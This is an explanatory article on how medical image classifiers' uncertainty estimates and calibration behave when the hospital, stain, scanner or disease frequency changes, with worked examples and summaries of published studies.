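# Uncertainty estimates in medical imaging when the hospital, the stain or the organ changes

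## How a medical image model expresses uncertainty, and what changes between hospitals

A medical image model is a computer program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture of a patient's body or tissue and returns an answer such as "tumour", a cancer grade or the outline of an organ. Developers train it on images that specialists have labelled. The model can also return an uncertainty estimate, a number the clinician can use to judge how far to rely on that answer. A pathologist may go on to the next slide after reading "tumour, 0.98", but will probably look again after reading "tumour, 0.55".

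Developers usually check a model's answers and uncertainty estimates on in-domain data, which are test images from the same hospitals, scanners and patient groups as the training images. An external hospital (one that contributed no images to training or tuning) prepares tissue differently, uses other scanners and treats other patients. Any such difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a domain shift. Models often make more mistakes under domain shift. Clinicians could tolerate this if the stated uncertainty also rose, because the doubtful cases would then be sent back to them, but it may not rise.

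### From tissue to tiles

Pathologists diagnose most solid tumours from thin slices of tissue, and Dammak, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe how such a slice becomes a digital image in *Decoding (digital) histopathology*. Laboratory staff first fix the specimen by soaking it in a formaldehyde solution, which links its proteins together and stops decay. Too little fixation damages the shape of the cells. The staff then replace the water in the tissue with paraffin wax, set the tissue in a wax block and cut sections 2 to 5 thousandths of a millimetre thick. According to *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, thinner sections look brighter and have less contrast in the image, while thicker ones lose some of the fine texture of the cell nuclei.

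An unstained section is almost transparent, so laboratories routinely stain it with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns the rest of the cell and the material between cells pink. It is hard to tell from ordinary multi-hospital data how much staining varies, because everything else varies too. In *Staining normalization in histopathology*, Khan, Härkönen and colleagues (2026) therefore used slides from a quality-assessment scheme. Sections from the same blocks of normal skin, kidney and colon went to 66 laboratories in 11 countries, and each laboratory stained them by its daily routine. The colours varied drastically, even though a single scanner digitised all the slides.

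That dataset has only one slide per laboratory, so it cannot be used to distinguish a laboratory's usual staining from day-to-day variation. *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* reports measurements by Gray and colleagues in which the ratio of haematoxylin to eosin differed by 0.47% on average within a day and by 8.32% between days. A hospital's new slides can therefore come to differ from its own training images even without new equipment. *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* lists causes of stain variation, including stain solutions that degrade in storage and pathologists who prefer more of one dye.

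A slide scanner then photographs the section under its cover glass to produce a whole-slide image, which can exceed 100,000 pixels on each side and 10 gigabytes. At the same nominal magnification of 40×, one scanner may record 0.5 thousandths of a millimetre per pixel and another 0.25. Their lenses also differ in sharpness, and their software compresses the file in different ways. Scanners also change the colour. *Stain Normalization of Histopathological Images Based on Deep Learning* describes one set of slides that came out pinkish from an Aperio scanner and more purple from a Hamamatsu. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of sarcomas (cancers of bone and soft tissue) and tumours that resemble them, image colours grouped mainly by scanner and less by the laboratory that stained the slides.

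Most networks cannot process a whole slide at once, so software cuts it into square tiles, perhaps 1,024 pixels wide, and the network processes them one by one. A pathologist who gets a folded or badly stained section can usually ask for another, as Dammak and colleagues point out, but the network can only process the tiles it is given.

### From scanner to file

Radiology images need no tissue stain, but scanner settings change their appearance in much the same way. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, describe these settings for each type of scan. In MRI, the timing and angle of the radio pulses determine how bright each tissue looks. X-ray images depend on the energy, dose and angle of the beam. CT images depend on settings such as slice thickness, pixel size and dose, which vary much less between machines. Each manufacturer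 also applies undisclosed processing before the scanner saves the file. Where staff inject a contrast agent, its dose and timing also affect the image, according to *Crohn's disease*, a review of image analysis in that illness. Routine care produces images from a mix of scanners and settings. The 427 MRI examinations in *Deep learning for automatic segmentation of vestibular schwannoma*, a study of a benign tumour near the ear, came from four manufacturers' machines with magnets between 1.0 and 3.0 tesla.

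Guo and colleagues measured how much diagnostic performance drops when the scanner changes. They trained convolutional networks (networks that pass small learned filters across the picture) on images from one manufacturer, or group of manufacturers, and tested them on another's, using seven public datasets. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC fell on average by 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. This order is tentative because only two of the datasets were MRI and one was X-ray. Results also varied widely around the averages. A prostate MRI network trained on Siemens scans dropped from 0.791 to 0.505 on other makers' scans, while the network trained on the other makers' scans dropped by only 0.035 on Siemens scans.

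A scanner comparison of this kind doesn't show how much of the loss between two hospitals comes from the machines. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, were unusually well placed to study that question because two Spanish hospitals owned the same model of Fujifilm X-ray machine. They trained a convolutional network to recognise COVID-19 on 300 chest X-rays from the first hospital. Its AUROC was 0.098 lower on Fujifilm images from the second hospital. It was 0.189 lower on images from a Carestream machine there, which used different image processing. On images from a General Electric machine, which also translates radiation into brightness by a different rule, it was 0.335 lower, and the network performed at chance level.

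The first of those losses, almost a tenth of a point, seems to come from something about the patients or the hospital's way of working. The machine model and the radiologists' labelling criteria were the same, and half the images in each test set showed COVID-19. With 94 images per test set, the true loss could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.15.

### Kinds of domain shift

Pixels are therefore only part of what changes. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes the differences using three variables: X for the image, Y for the label the model has to predict, and Z for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. P(Y) is the frequency of each label, and P(X given Z) describes how a given anatomy appears in an image. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues, 2023) describes similar differences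 using older machine learning terms. The two sets of terms correspond roughly as follows.

| What changes | Castro and colleagues | Jahanifar and colleagues | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image appearance | Acquisition shift, P(X given Z) | Covariate shift, P(X) | New scanner or stain |
| Disease frequency | Prevalence shift, P(Y) | Prior shift, P(Y) | More cancers per hundred slides |
| Disease type or form | Manifestation shift, P(Z given Y) | Class-conditional shift, P(X given Y) | Late-stage tumours in place of early ones |
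| Labelling practice | Annotation shift, P(Y given X) | Posterior shift, P(Y given X) | Trainees in place of senior readers |

Castro and colleagues add population shift, a change in P(Z), for hospitals whose patients differ in age, sex, ancestry or habits. The most extreme case in the third row is a disease that the training set did not contain. No answer the model can give is then correct, so it can at best signal that something is wrong.

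A hospital that knows its own disease frequency can correct for a change in P(Y) with fairly simple arithmetic. For a change in labelling practice, Castro and colleagues see no clear solution short of labelling images again. Choosing the right remedy requires knowing which kind of shift has occurred, and the model's outputs may not reveal it. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) explains that a scanner that makes tissue look slightly more suspicious can increase the number of positive answers just as a real rise in disease would, and that a correction for disease frequency assumes nothing else has changed. That assumption seldom holds between real sites. In *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022), the skin images used for training came from clinics in the United States and those used for testing came from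 Australia and New Zealand, so equipment, patients, disease frequency and season all changed at once.

Hospitals can also differ in how they label images, which determines what counts as a mistake. In the Gleason 2019 collection of prostate tissue, used in *Improving Medical Image Classification with Label Noise Using Dual-uncertainty Estimation* (2021), six pathologists with between 1 and 27 years of experience graded samples independently and disagreed on some of them. If two hospitals grade the same image differently, a prediction counted as correct at one will be counted as wrong at the other. An uncertainty estimate computed from the image alone can't detect this difference, because nothing in the pixels shows it.

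### Confidence from a single network

A classification network ends in one raw number, or logit, for each class. A formula called the softmax turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax confidence is the largest of the probabilities a network assigns to its classes. Suppose a network sorts tiles into tumour, healthy and inflamed, and gives one tile the logits 3, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the confidence is 0.84. Apart from rounding, the probabilities add up to one for every input, including a smear of ink or a piece of an organ absent from the training data. *GrandQC* says, in a discussion of damaged slides, that pathology models often fail silently. One reason is that the softmax formula has no option for "none of these".

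Softmax confidence also tends to be too high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on everyday photographs. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the smaller network's confidence nearly matched its accuracy. They suggest this happens because, once a large network classifies almost all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss (the penalty it tries to minimise) by making the same answers more confident.

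Their favoured repair was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one fitted number T before the softmax:

pₖ(T) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With T = 2, the model still classifies the tile above as tumour, but its confidence drops from 0.84 to 0.63. Developers find T using a tuning set of labelled images not used in training, choosing the value that gives the true labels the highest likelihood. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) write the same method with β = 1/T and prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits leaves every predicted class unchanged. They also warn that if the tuning set is so small that the network makes no errors on it, the best-fitting T is zero, and the correction makes the model more overconfident.

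In a task with only two classes, temperature scaling also leaves the cases in the same order of confidence. The confidence values all shrink or grow together, so the tenth most doubtful case is still the tenth most doubtful afterwards. Scaling can therefore bring confidence closer to accuracy on the tuning hospital's images without making the model any better at singling out its errors. Whether T suits another hospital depends on whether the gap between confidence and accuracy is similar there.

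### Repeated predictions

Other methods collect several predictions for one image and measure how much they agree. If pₛ is the list of class probabilities from prediction s, the average of all S predictions is p̄ = (1/S) Σₛ pₛ.

Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions for the same image from one network. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, originally to stop the network from memorising its training images. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that this training can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference, which uses a range of plausible networks instead of a single best one. To make predictions, the software leaves dropout on and runs the image through the network S times. Run s gives the class probabilities pₛ = softmax(f(x; w, mₛ)), where f gives the logits, x is the image, w is the network's weights, and mₛ is the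 random pattern of units switched off in that run.

A deep ensemble consists of S networks trained separately from different random weights, so pₛ = softmax(f(x; wₛ)). It requires S rounds of training, whereas dropout requires only extra runs of one trained network. Test-time augmentation also uses one network but alters the image, for instance by flipping it or shifting its colours, so pₛ = softmax(f(aₛ(x); w)), where aₛ is the alteration. This can show whether a small change of colour is enough to switch the prediction from "tumour" to "healthy".

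Researchers boil the S predictions down to one number in several ways. Predictive entropy measures how evenly the average prediction spreads over the classes:

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ

It is zero when all the probability sits on one class and highest when every class is equally likely. A single network has a predictive entropy too, with its own p in place of the average. Sample variance takes the probability of one class, usually the predicted one, and measures its scatter across the runs:

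Vₖ = (1/(S−1)) Σₛ (pₛₖ − p̄ₖ)²

Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions from the entropy of their average:

I = H(p̄) − (1/S) Σₛ H(pₛ)

The subtraction separates two sources of uncertainty, which Zou, Chen and colleagues (2023) call aleatoric and epistemic in *A Review of Uncertainty Estimation and its Application in Medical Imaging*. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the image or its label, and more training data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more data could in principle reduce. Zou and colleagues include uncertainty about unfamiliar kinds of image in this second category.

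Suppose two networks each estimate the probability that a tile shows tumour. On a blurred tile, both give 0.5. On a tile of unfamiliar tissue, one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit for both tiles (with logarithms to base 2). On the blurred tile, the mutual information and the variance are zero because the networks give the same probability. On the unfamiliar tile, the mutual information is 0.92 bits and the variance is 0.48. Mutual information and variance thus represent uncertainty in the model, the average entropy of the separate predictions represents ambiguity in the image, and predictive entropy represents both together. Test-time augmentation fits this scheme less well, since the spread in its predictions comes from changes to the image, and researchers more often read that spread as a sign of ambiguity in the image.

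These uncertainty estimates depend on the networks disagreeing about images they haven't learned to interpret, but the formulas don't guarantee that they will. Five networks trained on one laboratory's slides may all have learned the same shortcut, such as treating dark purple as a sign of tumour. They will then agree confidently about slides with a darker stain from elsewhere. How often this happens has to be measured experimentally.

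### Three jobs for an uncertainty estimate

The first job is calibration, agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Guo and colleagues put the ideal formally: among all cases with confidence p, a proportion p should be correct. Out of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, one expects 80 right ones. To measure the departure from this, they sort n predictions into bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin B, and average the gaps with the bins' sizes as weights. This is the expected calibration error (ECE):

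ECE = Σ_B (|B|/n) × |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

A hypothetical model labels 100 tiles at its home hospital. It assigns a confidence of 0.95 to 60 tiles and gets 54 right, for an accuracy of 0.90. It assigns 0.70 to the other 40 and gets 26 right, for an accuracy of 0.65. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. At a new hospital, the model assigns the same confidences to the same numbers of tiles but gets only 45 of the 60 and 22 of the 40 right. Accuracy falls to 0.75 and 0.55, and the ECE rises to 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.18. A clinician who saw only the confidences would not notice the drop in accuracy.

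A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't help identify its errors. If a model assigned 0.80 confidence to every tile and was right on 80% of them, its ECE would be zero, but its right and wrong answers would all have the same score.

That hint is the second job, misclassification detection, the use of uncertainty to separate wrong answers from right ones. The usual measure is AUROC again, this time with the model's mistakes as the positive cases and the uncertainty u as the score:

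AUROC = P(u of a mistake > u of a right answer) + ½ P(the two are equal)

This AUROC does not directly measure how well the model diagnoses, though the two are easy to confuse in published tables. In the example above, it is 0.69 at the home site and 0.61 at the new one. At the new site, the confidences are badly wrong as probabilities, but they still rank the tiles somewhat better than chance.

A hospital might use that ordering for abstention, which means withholding the model's answer on uncertain cases and passing them to a clinician. The accuracy-reject curve shows what it would gain. The horizontal axis gives the share of cases rejected, most uncertain first, and the vertical axis gives the accuracy on the rest. At home, the curve rises from 80% with nothing rejected to 90% once the 40 less confident tiles are gone. At the new site it rises from 67% to 75%. Abstention helps at both,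 but a manager who set the cut-off at home to secure 90% would get 75% at the new site, with the same number of tiles sent for review. (Conformal prediction takes another route and outputs a set of possible labels with a chosen maximum error rate, under stated assumptions.)

The third job, out-of-distribution detection, is to flag inputs of a kind absent from the training data, such as another organ, an unknown disease or a slide full of air bubbles. AUROC applies as before, with the unfamiliar images as the positive cases. Many studies also report the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate, which is the share of familiar images flagged by mistake when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. A rate of 0.40 would mean 400 false alarms in every 1,000 familiar tiles, too many for a laboratory to tolerate for long. Some papers treat the familiar images as positive instead,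 which changes the figure, so readers need to check which convention each paper uses before comparing results.

A method can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, and sometimes the tasks require opposite results. If the network correctly classifies a tile with an unfamiliar stain, an out-of-distribution detector should flag the tile, but a misclassification detector should not.

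## Why calibration at one hospital need not hold at another

Calibration describes a model and a group of patients together. Let a(c) be the share of right answers among cases that get confidence c at a given hospital. A model that is calibrated there, so that a(c) = c, stays calibrated at a second hospital only if a(c) is the same at both. This can hold even if the second hospital sends many more doubtful cases. The model's overall accuracy will then be lower there, but so will its average confidence, which clinicians can see.

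*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a 0.9 probability of illness to a set of patients at two hospitals. At one hospital 85% of them are ill, and at the other 95%. A developer who pools equal numbers from both will find that 90% are ill and may conclude that the model is calibrated, although it is miscalibrated at both hospitals. Wald and colleagues treat this difference between hospitals as a sign that the model relies on features whose link with the disease varies from place to place.

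### The 2019 benchmark and its successors

A benchmark by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, is the standard evidence that calibration often fails to carry over. They trained convolutional networks on everyday photographs, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew, with every uncertainty method they used. Good calibration on the original test images did not usually predict good calibration on the distorted ones.

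The methods differed in how much calibration they lost. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a single network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.288 or more on the worst quarter of the distorted test sets. This threshold was 0.180 with temperature scaling, 0.174 with Monte Carlo dropout and 0.110 with a deep ensemble of ten networks. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of ten.

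Artificial blur is a poor substitute for the differences between hospitals, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025) used real shifts in eight tasks. Four of the tasks were medical and used tissue slides with different staining, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and mammograms. They trained 420 networks, some convolutional and some transformers (a newer design that compares all parts of an image with one another). Averaging three networks still improved calibration on shifted images. Fine-tuning a foundation model, which is a large network already trained on a huge general collection of data, also improved it, and combining the two methods gave the best results. But changes that improved calibration on shifted images often worsened it on images like those used in training, so a developer who tunes only for the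 home hospital may well pick the wrong method for other hospitals.

### A change in case mix

Suppose a network gives 200 tiles a confidence of 0.8. Half are clean, and it gets all 100 right. The other half contain crushed cells, and it gets 60 of those right. It is right on 160 of 200, or 80%, so it is perfectly calibrated at this score. A second hospital handles its tissue more roughly, and of every 100 tiles that score 0.8 there, 10 are clean and 90 contain crushed cells. If the network is as accurate on each kind of tile as before, it gets 10 + 54 = 64 right. Its accuracy at a confidence of 0.8 has dropped from 80% to 64% because the mix of tiles has changed.

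Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study this hidden variation, which they call grouping loss. For squared error, the grouping loss is the average variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score, which is 0.2² = 0.04 for the tiles above. The range of true probabilities also limits how far accuracy can shift. With groups at 1.0 and 0.6, accuracy stays between those two values whatever the proportions, and if every tile had a true probability of 0.8, the proportions wouldn't affect accuracy. Recalibration can't separate the groups, because it gives all cases with the same old score the same new one.

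Nobody knows the true probability for a single image, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They take images with similar confidence, split them into groups using the network's internal features, and compare how often the network is right in each group. They tested 15 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. On ordinary test photographs they found little or no grouping loss, but on paintings, toys, tattoos and other renderings of the same objects, most networks had a substantial loss. After recalibration, one network's confidence matched its accuracy on average, but it was strongly overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. They did not test medical images, though a hospital with enough labelled slides could do the same check.

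### A change in disease frequency

In the case-mix example, each tile kept its own chance of a right answer. When disease frequency changes, that chance changes too, because the probability that a given image shows disease depends partly on how common the disease is. By Bayes' rule,

odds of disease given the image = (how many times likelier the image is with disease than without) × (odds of disease before seeing the image)

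At a hospital where half the tiles show tumour, a network correctly gives one image a tumour probability of 0.8. The odds of tumour before seeing the image are 1 to 1, and a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Images like this one must therefore be four times as common among tumour tiles as among healthy ones. At a second hospital, 10% of tiles show tumour, so the odds beforehand are 1 to 9. The same image now gives odds of 4 × 1/9 = 4/9, or a probability of 31%. The network still returns 0.8, although the tile is more likely to be healthy.

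Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect in 30 medical tasks, including X-ray, MRI and microscopy. They calibrated each network on data with one set of class frequencies, then tested it on sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew with the mismatch. Temperature scaling did not solve the problem, because in a two-class task it can move a predicted probability of 0.8 towards 0.5 but not past 0.5 to 0.31.

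To fix this, they also added a constant to each class's logit and fitted these constants on the tuning cases, weighted by the new hospital's class frequencies. This kept calibration error close to zero over the whole range. The method needs an estimate of the new hospital's disease frequencies but no labelled images from it, and small errors in the estimate did little harm. Yet of 53 papers they found that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

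### Why several networks can be wrong together

An ensemble gives little warning of an error when its members rely on the same shortcut. Suppose five networks all treat dark purple as a sign of tumour, and each gives a healthy but darkly stained tile a tumour probability of 0.97. Their mutual information and a newer disagreement score from *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) are both zero, and their predictive entropy is only 0.19 bits. All three scores are too low to flag the tile for review by a pathologist.

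The networks in an ensemble may not all share a mistake like this. *Shifts* (2021), which introduced a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, suggests that each network picks up different misleading patterns and that averaging partly cancels them. That is plausible for patterns a network finds by chance, but every network can pick up an easily learned cue that runs through all the training slides.

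Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, trained ensembles of three networks on images of handwritten digits. They coloured most or all of the training images according to class, making colour a misleading cue, then tested the networks on uncoloured digits. When the cue was strong enough, the networks disagreed almost as much as the formula allows, and each gave its own answer a probability near 1. A shared shortcut can therefore raise uncertainty. But when the cue was a single coloured pixel in every training image, the networks began to agree again later in training.

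Wimmer and colleagues removed the cue at test time, so the networks had to use other features. At a new hospital with a darker stain, the cue is still present but is associated with the wrong class. Networks that rely on darkness will then probably make the same wrong prediction, and the ensemble's estimated uncertainty will be low.

Experiments with larger photographs also give reason to doubt the usefulness of disagreement between networks. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that mutual information between convolutional networks was poor at flagging images from three unfamiliar datasets. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that disagreement contributed little to uncertainty on unfamiliar data, and that one larger network could match an ensemble's benefits. By contrast, Ovadia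 and colleagues found that doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or strong distortion. This conflict has limited bearing on the usefulness of disagreement, because the ensemble advantage that Ovadia and colleagues measured came from the averaged prediction.

Foundation models may make shared errors more common. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) reports that networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model tend to settle on similar solutions. Roschewitz and colleagues got their strong results with ensembles drawn from classifiers built on several foundation models, so those results may not apply to a hospital that fine-tunes one model five times. Training the members separately doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a robotics study, compared an ensemble whose members shared part of their network with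 one whose members did not. Separate training roughly halved the overconfidence, but intervals that should have contained the true value 68% of the time still contained it only 15% of the time.

### Confidence far from the training images

Neither an ensemble nor Monte Carlo dropout explicitly compares a new input with the training data, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out for networks that replace engineering simulations. For a very common type of network, mathematical analysis suggests that confidence can rise as images become less like the training images.

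Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such networks become almost certain of one class along nearly every direction away from the origin. Each pattern of active and inactive units corresponds to a region of possible inputs, and inside a region every logit is a straight-line function of the input. There are only finitely many regions. If one multiplies an input x by a growing number α, it therefore ends up in one region for good, where

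zₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + bₖ

Here vₖ and bₖ are fixed for each class k. As α grows, the logit of the class with the largest slope vₖ · x exceeds the others by a steadily growing margin. With two classes, slopes of 2 and 1 and both bₖ equal to zero, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10. Temperature scaling with T = 2 halves the gap between the logits, so the confidence still approaches 1, but more slowly. The proof requires that no two classes have the same vₖ, a condition Hein and colleagues consider very mild.

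Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. To test whether the effect still occurs within those bounds, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixels back into the valid range. The network was still more than 95% confident on nearly all of the clipped images.

The network's confidence was less extreme on real photographs. It averaged 0.95 on familiar test images and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, for which none of its ten classes was correct. The second figure is far too high, but confidence still separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.85. Extra training to make the network unsure about noise cut its confidence on house numbers to 0.26, but confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a set of similar-looking photographs with other classes. Slides from another hospital look much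 like the training slides, so the CIFAR-100 result is probably the better guide to how well noise training would work on them.

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the argument to ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. They proved that softmax confidence, variance, predictive entropy and mutual information all settle at fixed values as one input feature grows without limit. Those values need not indicate certainty, since the members could settle on different classes. But once the values have settled, moving the input even further away does not raise the uncertainty.

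This proof has exceptions too. It requires every logit of every ensemble member to respond to every input feature in the final region, and in a two-dimensional toy problem an ensemble trained for diversity largely avoided the pattern. Ulmer and Cinà also left open whether the result covers GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU common in newer networks. The theorems describe inputs infinitely far from the training data, and another hospital's slides are not that far away. They show that the design of these networks does not force confidence down on strange inputs, but they do not predict how confident a network will be on slides stained slightly pinker.

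### Why good calibration does not guarantee good error ranking

Ovadia and colleagues and Wald and colleagues both warn about a model that ignores the image and always reports the base rate. If 30% of tiles show tumour, the model always answers "healthy" with confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is calibrated, but its AUROC for misclassification detection is 0.5. At a hospital where 10% of tiles show tumour, it is right 90% of the time but still reports 0.7, so it is no longer calibrated.

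A model can also be badly calibrated and still separate its errors perfectly from its correct predictions. A model that is right on half its tiles, with confidence 0.99 when it is right and 0.98 when it is wrong, has an ECE of about 0.49. But its AUROC for misclassification detection is 1, and a hospital that sent every tile with confidence below 0.985 to a pathologist would catch all the errors.

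The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, contains both qualities. Ovadia and colleagues split it as follows:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

In this formula, uncertainty depends only on how common each label is. Reliability is the calibration error, so lower is better, and resolution measures how well the predictions separate cases with different outcome rates. The base-rate model scores zero on both. Under shift, a method can also do better than others on one measure and worse on the other. When Ovadia and colleagues scrambled more and more of the data in an ad-click prediction task, the ensemble had lower calibration error than the other methods over most of the range, but its resolution fell fastest.

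A change in disease frequency doesn't affect the AUROC for diagnosis, which compares diseased cases with healthy ones regardless of their proportions. It can change the AUROC for misclassification detection, because the mix of errors changes. For example, two tiles might have tumour probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at the hospital where half the tiles show tumour. The network labels the first "tumour" and the second "healthy", both with confidence 0.8. At the hospital with 10% tumour, the correct probabilities are 0.31 and 0.03, so "healthy" is the better label for both, with confidence 0.69 and 0.97. Only the first tile should be near the front of the review queue, but the uncorrected confidences rank the two equally.

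### When calibration does carry over

A known change in disease frequency is the easiest case to handle. In theory, the correction tested by Godau and colleagues works if the disease causes the appearance of the image, which is a reasonable assumption for a tumour, and if each class looks the same at both hospitals. Their experiments met the second condition by design because they changed only the proportion of images in each class within each dataset. A hospital might come close to meeting this condition when it moves a model from a referral clinic to a screening programme but keeps the same laboratory and scanner. The frequency may be hard to obtain, because medical records give the number of patients with cancer, while many networks classify image tiles.

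A more ambitious approach is to train on data from many hospitals. Wald and colleagues show that a classifier calibrated at each of several hospitals is also calibrated on any mixture of their patients. A new hospital is rarely just a mixture of old ones, so they also prove a stronger result under a simple model of how hospitals differ. They divide the image features into stable ones, which relate to the disease in the same way everywhere, and spurious ones, whose relation to it varies between hospitals. If there are d spurious features, a linear classifier that is perfectly calibrated at more than 2d hospitals must give them zero weight, and will therefore be calibrated at every other hospital that fits the model.

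The first practical difficulty is that the theorem requires many hospitals. Ten spurious features would require at least 21 hospitals, and five hospitals would cover only two features. Real networks are also nonlinear, and a hospital has only a limited number of cases from which to estimate calibration. Wald and colleagues acknowledge both points and offer the theorem as motivation for their method rather than a full justification.

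A less obvious restriction is that the theorem gives every hospital the same disease frequency. It also excludes any direct effect of the hospital on the label, such as a different grading habit. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) has a related result for models calibrated within many overlapping subgroups, but there too the labels must be equally frequent in every environment. The two routes therefore rest on nearly opposite assumptions. The frequency correction requires that only disease frequency has changed, and the many-hospital theorem requires that it has not. Real hospitals usually differ in both frequency and appearance. (Conformal prediction has its own requirement, exchangeability, which such differences can also break.)

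Wald and colleagues fine-tuned a convolutional network with a penalty for poor calibration at each training hospital, then tested it on lymph-node tiles from a hospital it had not seen. Average accuracy rose from 66.7% to 75.8%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the original network's accuracy varied widely over the four training runs, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points. The comparison also measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the network's confidence was calibrated at the new hospital.

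## Experiments that change the scanner or the stain

Researchers cannot predict from theory how much a new scanner or a pinker stain will change a model's confidence, so they have to measure it. The cleanest test is to scan the same glass slide on several machines. Because the tissue, the stain and the correct answer stay the same, any change in the model's output must come from the scanning. Recolouring images by computer isolates the effect of the stain almost as well. Comparisons between clinics are more realistic, but the patients differ as well as the equipment.

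### The same slide on several scanners

*SCORPION* (2025) presents scans of 48 H&E slides on five machines from four manufacturers. Software aligned the scans and cut ten matching regions from each slide, which gave 480 pieces of tissue in five versions each. *UWarp* (2025) describes a similar test with five scans of each of 50 breast samples. A model that predicts how well a tumour will respond to chemotherapy scored every scan. Its scores agreed better between some pairs of scanners than others, and those from a 3DHistech machine correlated least with the rest. (A test of conformal prediction used 449 prostate slides that had gone through two machines.)

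*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) found that the outputs of foundation models trained on many laboratories' slides still vary with the scanner. It reduced the variation by adding a training penalty to a network that predicts a lung cancer mutation. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, used other regions of a slide to estimate how the scanner had shifted the model's internal features. Their correction brought the features of matching SCORPION regions 16.3% to 38.5% closer together. "Calibration" in their title refers to correcting this shift, which does not guarantee that a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

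Two other studies of rescanned slides address confidence more directly. Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) summarise both in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*. Thiringer and colleagues found that foundation models kept a largely stable AUROC across scanners while their probabilities shifted. Wen and colleagues found that such shifts gave a fixed threshold a different sensitivity on each scanner.

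A shift of this kind can distort the uncertainty estimates even if the model ranks tiles as well as before. Suppose a new scanner lowers the logit for tumour by 1 on every tile. A tile with a tumour probability of 0.73 drops to 0.50, and one with 0.27 drops to 0.12. The tiles keep their order, so the AUROC for diagnosis is unchanged. But the model's confidence, which was 0.73 for both tiles, is now 0.50 for the first and 0.88 for the second. A pathologist who reviews the least certain tiles will see fewer of those labelled "healthy", which is where the missed tumours are.

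Gao and colleagues observed a shift like this when they trained networks to tell dividing cells from look-alikes in breast cancer, using images from two scanners and testing on a third. One of the networks, a small convolutional network that learned to imitate a foundation model, had an F1 score of 0.725 on unseen scanners when its threshold was chosen on the familiar ones. F1 combines the share of dividing cells that the network finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. Adding one constant to the network's logits raised F1 to 0.762, as high as the score with a threshold chosen using the new scanner's labels.

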